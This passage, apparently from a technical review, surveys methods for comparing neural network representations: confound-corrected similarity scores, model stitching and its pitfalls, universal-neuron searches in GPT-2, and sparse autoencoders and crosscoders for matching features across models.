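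In image classifiers, the patterns of overlap between class directions were similarly consistent, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99 between seeds across four datasets. Visually similar classes, such as cats and dogs, tended to have closer directions. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found in toy models that changing superposition changes robustness, and vice versa. Its experiments on a larger image network could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because there was no way to control superposition directly.

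### Inputs that separate the properties

The most direct way to address a suspected confound is to test inputs that have one property without the other. In the pixel experiment, a researcher could put the pixel for cats on a photograph of a ship. A pixel network would treat the image as a cat, while an ordinary network would treat it as a ship.

When the confound is unknown, a researcher can use one network to construct the test inputs. The researcher gradually changes an unrelated image until the network's representation of it matches its representation of a target image. The changed image contains the features that produce this match, and perhaps little else. The researcher then checks whether another network's representations of the two images also match.

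*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) turns this into a score. If X is a set of images and X′ is a set constructed to match X's representations in network 1, the score is the CKA between network 2's representations of X and X′. The score can change when the networks swap roles. A network that uses both shape and texture would respond to a change in either, while one that uses only texture would not respond to changes in shape.

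*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) uses constructed images to separate features that nearly always occur together in photographs, such as a dog's fur and its ears. Networks that were more robust to adversarial changes agreed more often about these images, but their agreement was still too low to support full universality.

### Subtracting the similarity of the inputs

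A statistical correction is cheaper than new images. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, start from the fact that two photographs with similar pixels tend to have similar activations in the early layers of any network, even an untrained one. If K is a network's table of similarities between inputs and K⁰ is the table for the raw inputs, they calculate

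dK = K − αK⁰

where α is the number that makes the remaining entries as small as possible overall, as measured by the sum of their squares. They do this for both networks and then compare the two corrected tables with CKA or RSA.

One example is a comparison of first layers within two pairs of networks. One pair had heavily randomised weights, and the other consisted of a trained network and a second trained network derived from it. Ordinary CKA was 0.99 for the random pair and 0.95 for the trained pair. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 and 0.72, so the trained pair scored as more similar.

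The correction helped mainly in early layers. In a larger test, the researchers counted how many of 50 pairs of trained networks scored significantly higher than random ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, at most 28% of the pairs did so with ordinary CKA, and all of them did with the corrected version. From the fifth block on, no more than 4% did with the corrected version. The low share in these later blocks may partly reflect real differences, because the two networks in each pair had learned different categories.

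The method also removes only what the table of raw inputs captures. A single pixel has almost no effect on the overall similarity of two photographs, so the correction would probably leave the pixel confound in place. A researcher who knew about the pixel could subtract a table of distances based on that pixel alone. But when two properties are almost perfectly correlated, subtracting one also removes most of the other, and only new inputs can separate them. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that completely eliminates unknown confounds in complex images.

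### Several unlike test sets

Dujmović and colleagues recommend testing on a wider variety of datasets and combining RSA with other methods. Adding CKA offers little protection, because it uses the same inputs and can have the same confounds. Researchers have also planted shortcuts to test stitching, the subject of the next section. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, includes a test of whether a measure groups networks by the shortcuts they use.

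In the comparison of image models in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, described earlier, the ranking of model pairs by similarity depended on the test set. The ranking carried over better between similar kinds of dataset than between different kinds. Aircraft photographs and medical images gave rankings inconsistent with those from almost every other dataset. Scores varied most for pairs with middling similarity, so a middling score on one dataset is a particularly poor guide to the score on another.

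Testing on more datasets helps only if they differ in which properties occur together. Across ten collections of ordinary photographs, cats will always resemble dogs more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture. Silhouettes would be more informative because they keep the shape and remove the texture. If two networks agree on photographs even though one uses shape and the other uses texture, they should no longer agree on silhouettes.

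## Stitching one model onto another

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations, whereas similarity scores only compare the activations. A researcher joins the early layers of one trained network, the sender, to the late layers of another, the receiver, and measures how well the combination performs. If the receiver works as well with the sender's activations as with its own, this suggests but does not prove that the two networks represent their inputs in the same way.

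### How stitching works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a layer in each network. Keep the sender's layers up to that point and the receiver's layers after it, and freeze their weights.
2. Insert a small trainable map, the stitch, which turns the sender's activations into a vector of the right size for the receiver.
3. Train only the stitch, usually on the receiver's own task.
4. Compare the accuracy of the combined network on new inputs with the receiver's own accuracy.

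If A₁ is the kept part of the sender, B₂ is the kept part of the receiver and s is the stitch, the combined network's output for an input x is B₂(s(A₁(x))). The stitching penalty is

(lowest error of B₂(s(A₁(x))) over all permitted stitches s) − (error of the complete receiver)

A penalty near zero means that the networks are compatible at that layer. If the penalty is negative, the combination outperforms the receiver.

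A map is necessary because connecting the layers directly would fail even if the networks differed only in the order of their neurons. The map must also be weak, because one with many layers could learn the task from almost any activations, and its success would reveal nothing about the sender. Researchers therefore usually choose a linear map and apply the same one at every position in an image or to every token in a text. Even a linear map is only relatively weak, since one between two layers of 512 units has 512 × 512, or about 262,000, adjustable weights.

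### The case for stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They found that some early layers of a network trained to recognise scenes were compatible with AlexNet, an image classifier.

In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used stitching to choose between two views of training. In the "snowflakes" view, each successful network has internals that are incompatible with the others'. In the "Anna Karenina" view, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

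Their results favoured the Anna Karenina scenario. Networks of several designs, trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, could be stitched at every layer with a penalty of at most 3 percentage points. On ImageNet, networks that had learned their features without labels could be stitched to a network trained with labels, with a penalty of at most 5 points. Stitching in early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. As a control, they used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, which showed that the stitch was not learning the task by itself.

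CKA often gave a different answer. For one pair of CIFAR-10 networks, trained with and without labels, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer, while the stitching penalty never exceeded 3 points. Bansal and colleagues argue that CKA counts differences that don't matter to the task. Suppose that one layer has 100 uncorrelated units of equal variance, and a layer in another network has exact copies of them plus 1,000 units of random noise with the same variance. With plenty of inputs, the CKA between the layers is

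100 / (√100 × √1,100) ≈ 0.30

A stitch can give the noise units zero weight and recover the original layer perfectly.

Stitching can also be stricter than CKA. Shuffling the positions in an image representation leaves CKA unchanged, but a stitch that applies the same map at every position cannot undo the shuffle. A drawback of stitching is that the result depends on the task, because the task determines which differences are irrelevant and therefore ignored.

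### Late layers fit into early positions

Bansal and colleagues stitched only between corresponding layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tried every combination of layers in 16 small ResNets, a common type of image network. A layer from the sender could replace almost any layer at the same or an earlier relative depth in the receiver, often with an accuracy near 90%. The researchers had expected each layer to fit only one or two layers at a similar depth. Stitching early layers into late positions worked much less well.

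This was surprising because researchers usually assume that image networks discard detail from layer to layer, so a late layer should not be able to replace an early one. Hernandez and colleagues suggested three possible explanations. The networks may keep more detail than people think, the stitch may need to pass on only the class of the image, or the stitch may "hack" the receiver by producing activations that the receiver's early layers would never produce but that still lead to the right answer. They tested the hacking explanation by measuring how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own. The distances mostly supported it, but not strongly enough for a conclusion.

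Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence. For each layer of the receiver, they trained a detector to distinguish its normal activations from abnormal ones. The detectors flagged most stitched activations as abnormal, often with almost perfect separation, even though the stitched networks were accurate. This sometimes happened when they stitched a layer to itself, starting from a stitch that changed nothing, because training for accuracy moved the activations away from a perfect match.

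They also asked which layer of a network is most similar to a given layer of the same network. The answer should be the layer itself, as it always was with CKA. Stitching accuracy ranked the layer itself first only 64% of the time in ResNets and 24% in vision transformers. Many layers had almost equal accuracy, so small fluctuations may have determined which ranked first in some cases, but a score that hardly changes between very different layers is still a poor measure of similarity.

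### Networks that use different information

Hacking shows that a stitch need not reproduce the receiver's activations, but the sender might still need to have the same information as the receiver. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* with networks designed to use different information.

They gave each handwritten digit its own background colour, so that every 0 was on red and every 1 on green. A network can classify such images by shape or by colour. Their receiver had trained on digits with random background colours, so it had to use shape. One sender had trained on plain patches of colour with no digits. They joined the two networks before the first block of layers, then trained and tested the stitch on images with both cues. The combination was 99.9% accurate, compared with 97.8% for the receiver alone.

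The sender might still have passed on some information about shape, because the test images contained digits. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a receiver trained on greyscale digits, but trained and tested the stitch on the colour patches alone, which contained no shapes. The stitched model reached 100% accuracy at every layer, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on its own digits. The stitch had turned each colour into something that the receiver classified as a particular digit.

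Next they replaced the sender's activations with synthetic ones. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they picked a random vector and scattered points around it, then stitched this "clustered noise" into a network trained on ImageNet. They also stitched an ImageNet network into one that recognises ten birds from pictures of their songs, and tested networks trained on stylised ImageNet, where texture no longer reveals the class and shape matters more. The table gives the accuracy for several stitch positions.

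| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 4 | Before last layer | Receiver alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 5% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 76% |
| ImageNet, ten classes → birdsong | 15% | 25% | 46% | 88% | 78% |
| ImageNet → stylised | 58% | 62% | 65% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylised → ImageNet | 11% | 18% | 30% | 49% | 76% |

By the usual criterion for stitching, random noise is compatible with an ImageNet network from the third block onward, and networks trained on photographs and birdsong are compatible at the last layer.

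In another test, they stitched a digit network to itself but moved every label up by one, so that a 7 had to be classified as an 8. This also worked, especially in later layers. The network must represent 7s and 8s differently to tell them apart, so the stitch succeeded even though it joined different representations.

### Why separate clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues think that these stitches succeed mainly because the sender's activations form a well-separated cluster for each class. Any property can define the clusters, because the stitch only has to move each one to a place that the receiver assigns to the right class. They illustrate this with a digit network that was 98% accurate on its own. When they increased the radius of the noise clusters from 0.5 to 1, accuracy fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. A researcher could therefore choose a radius that made noise look better than, worse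 than or as good as the receiver's own representation.

At the last layer, some algebra shows why the receiver hardly matters. The receiver's final step multiplies its activations by a matrix W₂ to get a score for each class. With a linear stitch S and sender activations a, the combined network's scores are W₂Sa. The sender's own scores would be W₁a. Unless some of the receiver's class scores are redundant, there is always an S for which

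W₂S = W₁

With that stitch, the combined model gives the same answers as the sender, whatever the receiver has learned. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, prove a version of this for squared error, in which the best stitch has the same error as the sender. A stitch before the last layer therefore tests only how well a linear classifier can separate the classes in the sender's activations. The photographs that "fitted" the birdsong network at that point would have fitted almost any ten-class network.

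The algebra also gives reason to doubt that a negative penalty means the sender has the better representation. In the colour experiment, the colour-only sender raised the shape network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.9%. With the roles reversed, the shape network raised the colour-only network's accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%. On that reading, each representation would have to be better than the other. Stitching the shape network to itself also raised its accuracy, to 99.5%, so part of the gain came from the stitch.

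Stitching failed for noise in the first two blocks of the ImageNet network, and stitches with the stylised network never came close to the ImageNet network's accuracy. Smith and colleagues suggest that the stylised network did not separate its classes well enough, since it was only 56% accurate on its own images. They also trained these stitches only briefly and without tuning the settings, so some failures might disappear with more effort. In further tests with another network design, VGG19, they retrained the stitch from new random starts on the network that noise fitted worst, and accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.

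### Does training on another task weaken the criticism?

In ordinary stitching, researchers train the stitch on the receiver's own task. Many of the most striking results came from stitches trained on a different task. Nobody had claimed that a stitch trained to assign noise to ImageNet classes would measure similarity, and a defender of the method could say these tests show only that a stitch can learn a new set of labels. Smith and colleagues reply that they had to change the task because the sender might otherwise have leaked the information the receiver needed.

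Their first colour experiment is closer to ordinary use, since both networks could solve the task on which the stitch trained. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) have since obtained a similar result with photographs in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. Their sender had learned to classify CIFAR-10 by planted pixels, much like the networks in the RSA experiment of the previous section, and was barely better than chance without them. On images with the pixels, the sender's late layers still fitted a receiver trained on ordinary photographs. The case against ordinary stitching therefore does not depend on the change of task.

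A better defence is that the colour experiments fail Bansal and colleagues' own control. When Smith and colleagues replaced the colour-only sender with an untrained network, the untrained network also reached 100% with the greyscale receiver, because ten colours remain easy to separate after passing through random layers. A careful researcher would have concluded from this result that the task was too easy for the stitch.

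But that control would not catch the same problem in harder tasks. An untrained network fails at late layers because, unlike a trained network, it does not separate the classes of photographs. The control shows that training matters, but not that two trained networks separate the classes by the same properties.

Clustering cannot easily explain why a stitch succeeds at early layers, because those layers have not yet sorted the images into classes. But early layers also keep most of the original image, and Hernandez and colleagues found that untrained senders sometimes did well there too, because a stitch can undo much of what a few random layers have done.

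Bansal and colleagues' networks may well have shared many features. But accurate networks that separated the same classes in different ways would probably have passed the late-layer tests too, so passing them is little evidence of shared features (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

### Matching the receiver's activations

One repair is to stop training the stitch for accuracy. In direct matching, the researcher chooses the stitch that minimises the average of

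‖s(A₁(x)) − B₁(x)‖

where B₁(x) is the receiver's own activation vector for the same input at the point where the networks join. The labels play no part in this. Only afterwards does the researcher measure the accuracy of the combined network.

This tests for more than separability because images of the same class have different activations. A sender that encodes only the class could supply the receiver's average activation for a 7, but not the difference between a slanted 7 and an upright one.

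Balogh and Jelasity found that direct matching always identified a layer as most similar to itself. Between ResNets with different seeds, its accuracy was highest for the corresponding layer 66% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary stitching. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the detectors also classified the stitched activations as normal. For vision transformers, direct matching found the corresponding layer in only 12% of cases. CKA did better than either kind of stitching on both ResNets and vision transformers.

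Direct matching also counts errors in directions that the receiver's later layers ignore, a problem that stitching was meant to solve. Errors in other directions may grow as they pass through those layers. Insulla and colleagues prove that a close match guarantees a small penalty, but the guarantee weakens the more the later layers magnify differences. Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* that tiny mismatches at an early join in large image models could become large by the final layer.

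Planted cues can also make direct matching misleading. In the pixel experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues found high similarity in late layers even with direct matching. This makes sense if late activations mostly reflect the class, because the pixel then predicts most of what the stitch has to reproduce.

### Testing what the sender ignores

Athanasiadis and colleagues argue that the stitch has to be trained on images that reveal what the sender ignores. As in the previous section, they construct images, here starting from random noise, that give the sender nearly the same activations as the training images. They train the stitch so that the combined network responds to each constructed image as the complete receiver does, then test the combined network on ordinary images.

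If the sender uses only a planted pixel, the constructed image for a cat must contain the right pixel but doesn't have to show a cat. The complete receiver won't respond to this image as it does to a photograph of a cat, so the stitch learns the wrong responses and fails on ordinary images. If both networks use the same properties, the constructed image contains the properties the receiver uses, and the stitch can learn the right responses.

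They stitched four senders into one CIFAR-10 receiver: the receiver itself, a network trained from another seed, a network that learned its features without labels, and the pixel network. With ordinary stitching, all four had high similarity in late layers. With the constructed images, similarity fell more sharply the more the sender differed from the receiver, and for the pixel network it soon fell to chance.

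The drop seems to come from using the receiver's responses rather than from poor image quality. Training the stitch on the same constructed images with the correct labels gave results similar to those of ordinary stitching, so the images still contained enough information to separate the classes.

The method also helped when the researchers added pixel cues that neither network had seen in training. Ordinary stitches exploited these cues, but stitches trained on constructed images mostly did not.

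There is no independent measure of how similar two networks are, so Athanasiadis and colleagues could check the method only on image classifiers, in cases where the answer was fairly obvious. The constructed images can look nothing like photographs, so a low score may partly reflect how the networks react to inputs they would never normally receive.

### Swapping only what affects behaviour

*Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) addresses two other weaknesses of ordinary stitching. An ordinary stitch replaces the receiver's whole activation vector, so it needs only one workable vector for each possible answer. It can also use directions in the sender that don't affect the sender's own behaviour.

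Grant's method learns a rotation for each network that gathers the directions affecting its behaviour into a few dimensions. The researcher then uses activation patching between the models, copying those dimensions from one network to the other and leaving the rest of the receiving network's activations unchanged. The copying must work in both directions between the networks and between different inputs within each network, and the reported score is that of the worst direction of copying.

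Grant tested this on small networks that read a row of up to 20 symbols and must then respond the same number of times. If one network has counted five symbols and another three, copying the relevant dimensions from the first into the second should make the second respond five times. The copying worked across seeds between recurrent networks, which carry a running state from one symbol to the next. It needed about four dimensions, while an ordinary stitch was nearly perfect with only two.

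Copying mostly failed between recurrent networks and transformers, although RSA and CKA suggested considerable similarity. Earlier work explains the failure. Both kinds of network contain information about the count, but the transformers recompute it from the preceding symbols at every step, so changing their current state does not change the count as it does in a recurrent network.

Copying also revealed differences between recurrent networks trained to report the count, round it, or give its remainder after division by four. Each network had a usable internal number, but these numbers were not fully interchangeable. The networks and tasks were simple, and Grant acknowledges that the copied dimensions may include some irrelevant activity.

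### What success and failure each support

A successful ordinary stitch is good evidence that, at that layer, the sender's activations distinguish the test classes in a form that the stitch and the receiver's remaining layers can use. If an untrained sender fails in the same position, training produced that ability. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) likewise treats stitching as a test of compatibility, which does not establish that two representations contain the same information. Showing that two networks share a particular feature requires a test that a sender without that feature would fail.

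Researchers disagree about what a failed stitch shows. Smith and colleagues consider it uninformative, because a better stitch may exist. Balogh and Jelasity think ordinary stitching can still provide evidence that two representations are not similar. This is reasonable, since a method that finds compatibility so easily should find it when it exists. How much a failure means depends on how hard the researchers tried to find a working stitch.

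For example, Mai and colleagues stitched DINOv2, which learned from images alone, into SigLIP2, which learned from images and text, and tested the combination on satellite photographs. When they trained a stitch at the second layer only on the task, accuracy was 25.1%. When they first trained the stitch to reproduce SigLIP2's final activations and then trained it on the task, accuracy rose to 51.7%, close to the 53.5% that a linear classifier achieved with SigLIP2 alone. The two models were the same in both cases, so the lower accuracy came from poor training of the stitch.

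As a control, they also inserted the same kind of stitch into each model by itself, at the same layer and with the same training. If this self-stitch works and the stitch between the models still fails after several attempts, the training procedure is probably not the cause. The sender may lack information that the receiver needs, or may hold it in a form that the permitted stitch cannot convert. The sender may also just be less accurate, as the stylised sender was, so failure is the strongest evidence of different features when the two models perform about equally well on the test images.

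## Matching neurons and features between models

Similarity scores and stitching compare whole layers. Many interpretability claims are about smaller parts of a network, such as a neuron that responds to years. Two networks can have compatible layers even if only one contains such a neuron, so researchers match individual units between the networks to find out whether both contain one.

### Matching by correlated activity

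If two units respond to the same property, they should be active on the same inputs. Li and colleagues used this idea in 2015 to match units in image classifiers. For language models, the procedure is:

1. Run both models on the same text and record every unit's activation at every token.
2. Calculate the correlation between each unit in the first model and every unit in the second.
3. For each unit in the first model, keep the highest correlation.
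4. Repeat the search with a baseline that contains no true partners, and compare the results.

The baseline is necessary because the highest of many thousands of correlations will be above zero even if no unit has a partner.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models of the same size, trained on the same data from different seeds. They chose such similar models to get a rough upper limit on the agreement to expect after larger changes. Using 100 million tokens of text, they calculated for each neuron in one model:

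excess correlation = the average over the other four models of (highest correlation with any neuron − highest correlation with any random mixture of neurons)

The mixtures come from multiplying each layer's activations by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the activation space. They carry the same information as the neurons, so a neuron's excess correlation is high only if single neurons match it much better than arbitrary directions do. For example, a neuron with an average best correlation of 0.85 and a baseline of 0.25 has an excess of 0.60. With a baseline of 0.45, the excess would be only 0.40.

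Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged there is no principled threshold. In one medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4.2% in a small GPT-2. They suggested that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but they had too few models to tell.

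These figures are evidence against strong universality of neurons, but not against strong universality of features. Networks can encode the same features along different directions, so the figures do not mean that more than 95% of what each network learned is specific to its seed.

### What the universal neurons did

Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. The most common kind responded to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, some neurons fired most strongly on the letter itself and less strongly on tokens beginning with it. Others responded to the previous token (for example, whether it contained a comma), to the position in the text, or to grammatical properties such as negation. Some responded to topics, such as medicine or places in Canada. Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally fired strongly, as expected of neurons that each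 detect a single thing.

Gurnee and colleagues also examined how neurons affect the model's output by multiplying their output weights by the matrix that produces the token scores. "Prediction" neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and "suppression" neurons lower them. Prediction neurons became more common from about halfway through the network, until suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. This pattern appeared in all five seeds and largely held in five larger Pythia models. The agreement concerns neurons' effects on predictions, which correlated activity does not measure.

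### Sparse autoencoders

Comparing individual neurons can understate how much two networks agree. Suppose two features have independent strengths a and b with equal variance. One network has a neuron for each feature, and another has two neurons with activations (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The networks contain the same information, but no neuron in one has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other. If each neuron in the second network mixed 100 such features equally, the highest correlation would be 0.1.

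A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo this mixing. It turns an activation vector x into a larger number of values fᵢ(x), one for each item in its dictionary, and then reconstructs the vector from them:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = the sum over all i of fᵢ(x) × dᵢ

Each item is called a latent. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, wᵢ and bᵢ determine when latent i is active, and dᵢ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the average of

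‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (the sum over all i of fᵢ(x))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that only a few latents are active at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Another version, the TopK SAE, has no penalty and keeps only the K most active latents for each input.

In the second network of the example, feature a produces the vector (0.71, 0.71) when it occurs alone with strength 1. If every dᵢ has length 1, a latent pointing in that direction can reconstruct the vector with an activity of 1, while two latents aligned with the neurons would need a total activity of 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the latent that corresponds to the feature, as long as the features often occur separately. If SAEs recover a and b in both networks, the matching latents correlate at 1, even though the neurons do not.

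### A Transformer compared with a Mamba model

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba has no attention heads and carries information forward in a running state, so its parts have no obvious counterparts in Pythia. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. For every Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the latent with the highest correlation over one million tokens.

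They used two controls to separate the effect of architecture from other sources of disagreement. One compared Pythia with another Pythia model trained from a different seed, and the other compared two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Pythia and a random SAE with equally sparse activity | Below 0.2 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.681 |
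| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.725 |
| Two sets of SAEs on one Pythia model | 0.806 |

Neurons in Pythia and Mamba had an average best-match correlation of only 0.291, but more than a quarter of Pythia's SAE latents had a partner in Mamba with a correlation above 0.95. The SAEs therefore revealed agreement that comparing neurons missed. Matching latents also tended to lie at the same relative depth in the two models.

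The controls suggest that most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation comes from the SAEs. Retraining them on the same model lowers the average from 1 to 0.806. Changing the model's seed lowers it by another 0.081, and changing the architecture lowers it by 0.044 more, to 0.681. The controls are useful because 0.681 on its own could look like a substantial difference between architectures.

The estimate for architecture is less reliable than it appears, however. When Wang and colleagues started from Mamba's latents and searched for matches in Pythia, the average was 0.74, higher than between the two Pythia models. They attribute this to Mamba having more layers dominated by simple features, which are easier to match. For a third architecture, RWKV, the average was 0.61 when they started from Pythia and 0.49 when they started from RWKV. The averages therefore depend on which kinds of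 latent each dictionary contains, as well as on whether the models share features.

### Simple features match best

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how complex each latent was, based on its strongest activations. Simpler latents had closer matches across both seeds and architectures. Latents with correlations near 1 mostly fired on a single token, such as a punctuation mark. Latents for more abstract themes usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and latents with correlations below about 0.2 mostly had no clear meaning.

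The near-perfect matches are thus the least surprising. Every language model receives the current token as input, so a latent that fires on one token may reflect little more than that input. Finding such a latent in two models is weak evidence that they learned the same thing. Researchers can test this with untrained networks, as the next section explains.

Imperfect correlations are ambiguous too. One pair of latents, with a correlation of 0.68, responded to the word "in". GPT-4o described the Pythia latent as marking location or placement and the Mamba latent as marking time or location. If one latent fires only on a subset of the tokens on which another fires, both fire rarely, and their activations have equal strength whenever they fire, then

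correlation ≈ √(tokens in the subset / tokens in the larger set)

A correlation of 0.68 would then mean that the narrower latent is active on only 46% of the broader one's tokens. Two latents that fire on identical tokens but with different strengths can also have this correlation. Wang and colleagues saw this among abstract features, where two latents share a theme but respond more strongly to different examples of it, so they could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture.

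The result also depends on the test text. Suppose one model has a latent for "in" before a place or a time, and another has a latent for "in" before a place only. On text where half of these phrases concern places, the correlation would be about 0.71. On travel guides where 95% do, it would be about 0.97, although neither latent has changed. As with the confounds in the RSA experiments, the remedy is to test on text where the suspected alternatives would produce different activations.

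Pythia and Mamba were also trained on the same dataset, the Pile. The study is therefore good evidence that many features do not depend on the transformer architecture, but it cannot show that they would appear in a model trained on different text.

### Comparing the arrangement of features

Latents could also differ in detail between models while their directions form a similar pattern. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested this by pairing latents from two models by correlated activity, then comparing the geometry of their directions dᵢ. If the geometry is similar, the distances among the latents for anger, joy and tax in one model should follow a similar pattern to the distances among their partners in the other.

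They used two scores that are unaffected by rotation, RSA and SVCCA. They applied RSA to distances between latents instead of between inputs. SVCCA finds combinations of dimensions in the two spaces that correlate strongly across the paired latents. As a baseline, they repeated the calculation with randomly paired latents. The scores were high for middle layers in several pairs of models, and groups of latents for particular subjects, such as emotions, were also arranged similarly.

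This is evidence beyond correlated activity, because the score uses the directions that latents write, not the tokens on which they fire. But as with shuffled captions, beating random pairings shows only that some relation exists, which could be as broad as a division between latents for code and latents for prose. Features that occur together in the data can also force networks with different seeds into the same geometry, as Stevinson and colleagues found in toy networks.

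The scores also depend on which pairs are kept. Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces and similar tokens, and kept only pairs whose latents shared at least one keyword among their five most activating tokens. This raised the scores considerably. The filtering was reasonable, because pairing latents that have no true partner would hide any similarity among the rest. But the resulting scores measure similarity only among the latents that match well, not how much of the two dictionaries is similar. The main comparisons were also between models from the same developer, such as Gemma 1 and Gemma 2, which likely shared training data.

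### One dictionary for several models

Instead of training separate SAEs and searching for matches, researchers can train one dictionary on several models. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with three image models that had learned in different ways: DINOv2, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on labelled photographs. Each model has its own encoder, which turns its activations into values for the same 6,144 latents, and its own set of directions for turning those values back into activations. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder processes a batch of images, and the latents then have to reconstruct the activations of all three models. If Aⱼ is the activations of model j, Zᵢ the latent values from model i's encoder, and Dⱼ the directions for model j, the training error is

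the sum over all models j of ‖Aⱼ − ZᵢDⱼ‖

The latents from one model could partly reconstruct the activations of the others, so the models share information. More than 1,000 latents fired about equally often in all three models, but not necessarily on the same inputs. When one of the roughly 100 latents that contributed most to the reconstruction fired in one model, it fired in all three 50% to 80% of the time. This share declined for latents that contributed less.

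Latents that often fired together across models also tended to be important for reconstruction (correlation 0.63). Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are highly universal. Part of this correlation may be automatic, because their measure of importance uses a latent's average activation. Firing more often can increase both that average and the number of times a latent fires together with its counterparts in other models.

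They also compared the joint dictionary with SAEs trained on each model separately. Only 23% of the latents for SigLIP, 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for the vision transformer had a direction reasonably close to one in the separate SAE. They point out that joint training favours concepts that all the models represent, because those reduce the total error most. Some of the unmatched latents may be real shared features that separate SAEs miss, and others may exist only because of the joint objective. Two SAEs trained separately on the same model also differ, so comparing them would help show how much of the gap comes from joint training.

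### Crosscoders and their biases

A crosscoder is another kind of joint dictionary. It combines the activations of two models into one value fᵢ for each latent, and reconstructs both models from it:

x̂ᴬ = the sum over all i of fᵢ × dᵢᴬ

x̂ᴮ = the sum over all i of fᵢ × dᵢᴮ

If dᵢᴬ is long and dᵢᴮ is close to zero, the latent seems to be specific to model A. If both have similar lengths, researchers usually call the latent shared.

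Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this classification can depend on the training penalty. The original crosscoder adds a penalty of fᵢ × (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖) for each latent. Suppose a feature has strength 5 in both models and a direction of length 1 in each. The penalty is 5 × (1 + 1) = 10 for one shared latent and 5 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 10 for two separate latents, one for each model, so it doesn't prevent the crosscoder from splitting a shared feature in two. The penalty can also shrink a feature's direction to zero in one model when the feature is present there but weaker.

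Both problems occurred when they compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The crosscoder marked 3,176 latents as specific to the chat model, but most were also detectable in the base model. To fix this, they used a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents across a batch of inputs. The limit discourages splitting because a split pair counts as two active latents, while a shared latent counts as one. Most of the latents that this version marked as chat-specific passed their tests.

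Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) explain in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* that even a BatchTopK crosscoder favours shared latents, because a latent that reduces both models' errors is more useful than one that reduces only one model's. In artificial data with known features, crosscoders learned the shared features before those exclusive to one model. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) found that the standard method overestimates shared structure when two models' activations differ greatly. Some of the latents it classified as shared had exactly opposite directions in the two models.

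Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved some latents for each model and prevented them from contributing to the other model's reconstruction. On the artificial data, this recovered more of the exclusive features but usually also produced more false ones. In their main comparison of real models, they reserved 5% of the dictionary for exclusive latents. Because they chose that percentage rather than measuring it, the proportion of shared latents in such a dictionary is not evidence of how much two models agree.

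### When a shared code hides disagreement

Joint dictionaries can also guarantee agreement by construction. A crosscoder computes one value for each latent and uses it for both models, so the latent is always equally active in both. In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) tested each encoder separately, using the same three types of image model as Thasarathan and colleagues. They measured translation (whether latents computed from one model can reconstruct another's activations) and concept consistency (whether the same latents stand for the same concepts in both).

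| Method | Translation | Concept consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Crosscoder, combined encoders | 0.596 | 0.794 |
| Crosscoder, each encoder alone | 0.319 | 0.000 |
| Universal SAE | 0.731 | 0.435 |
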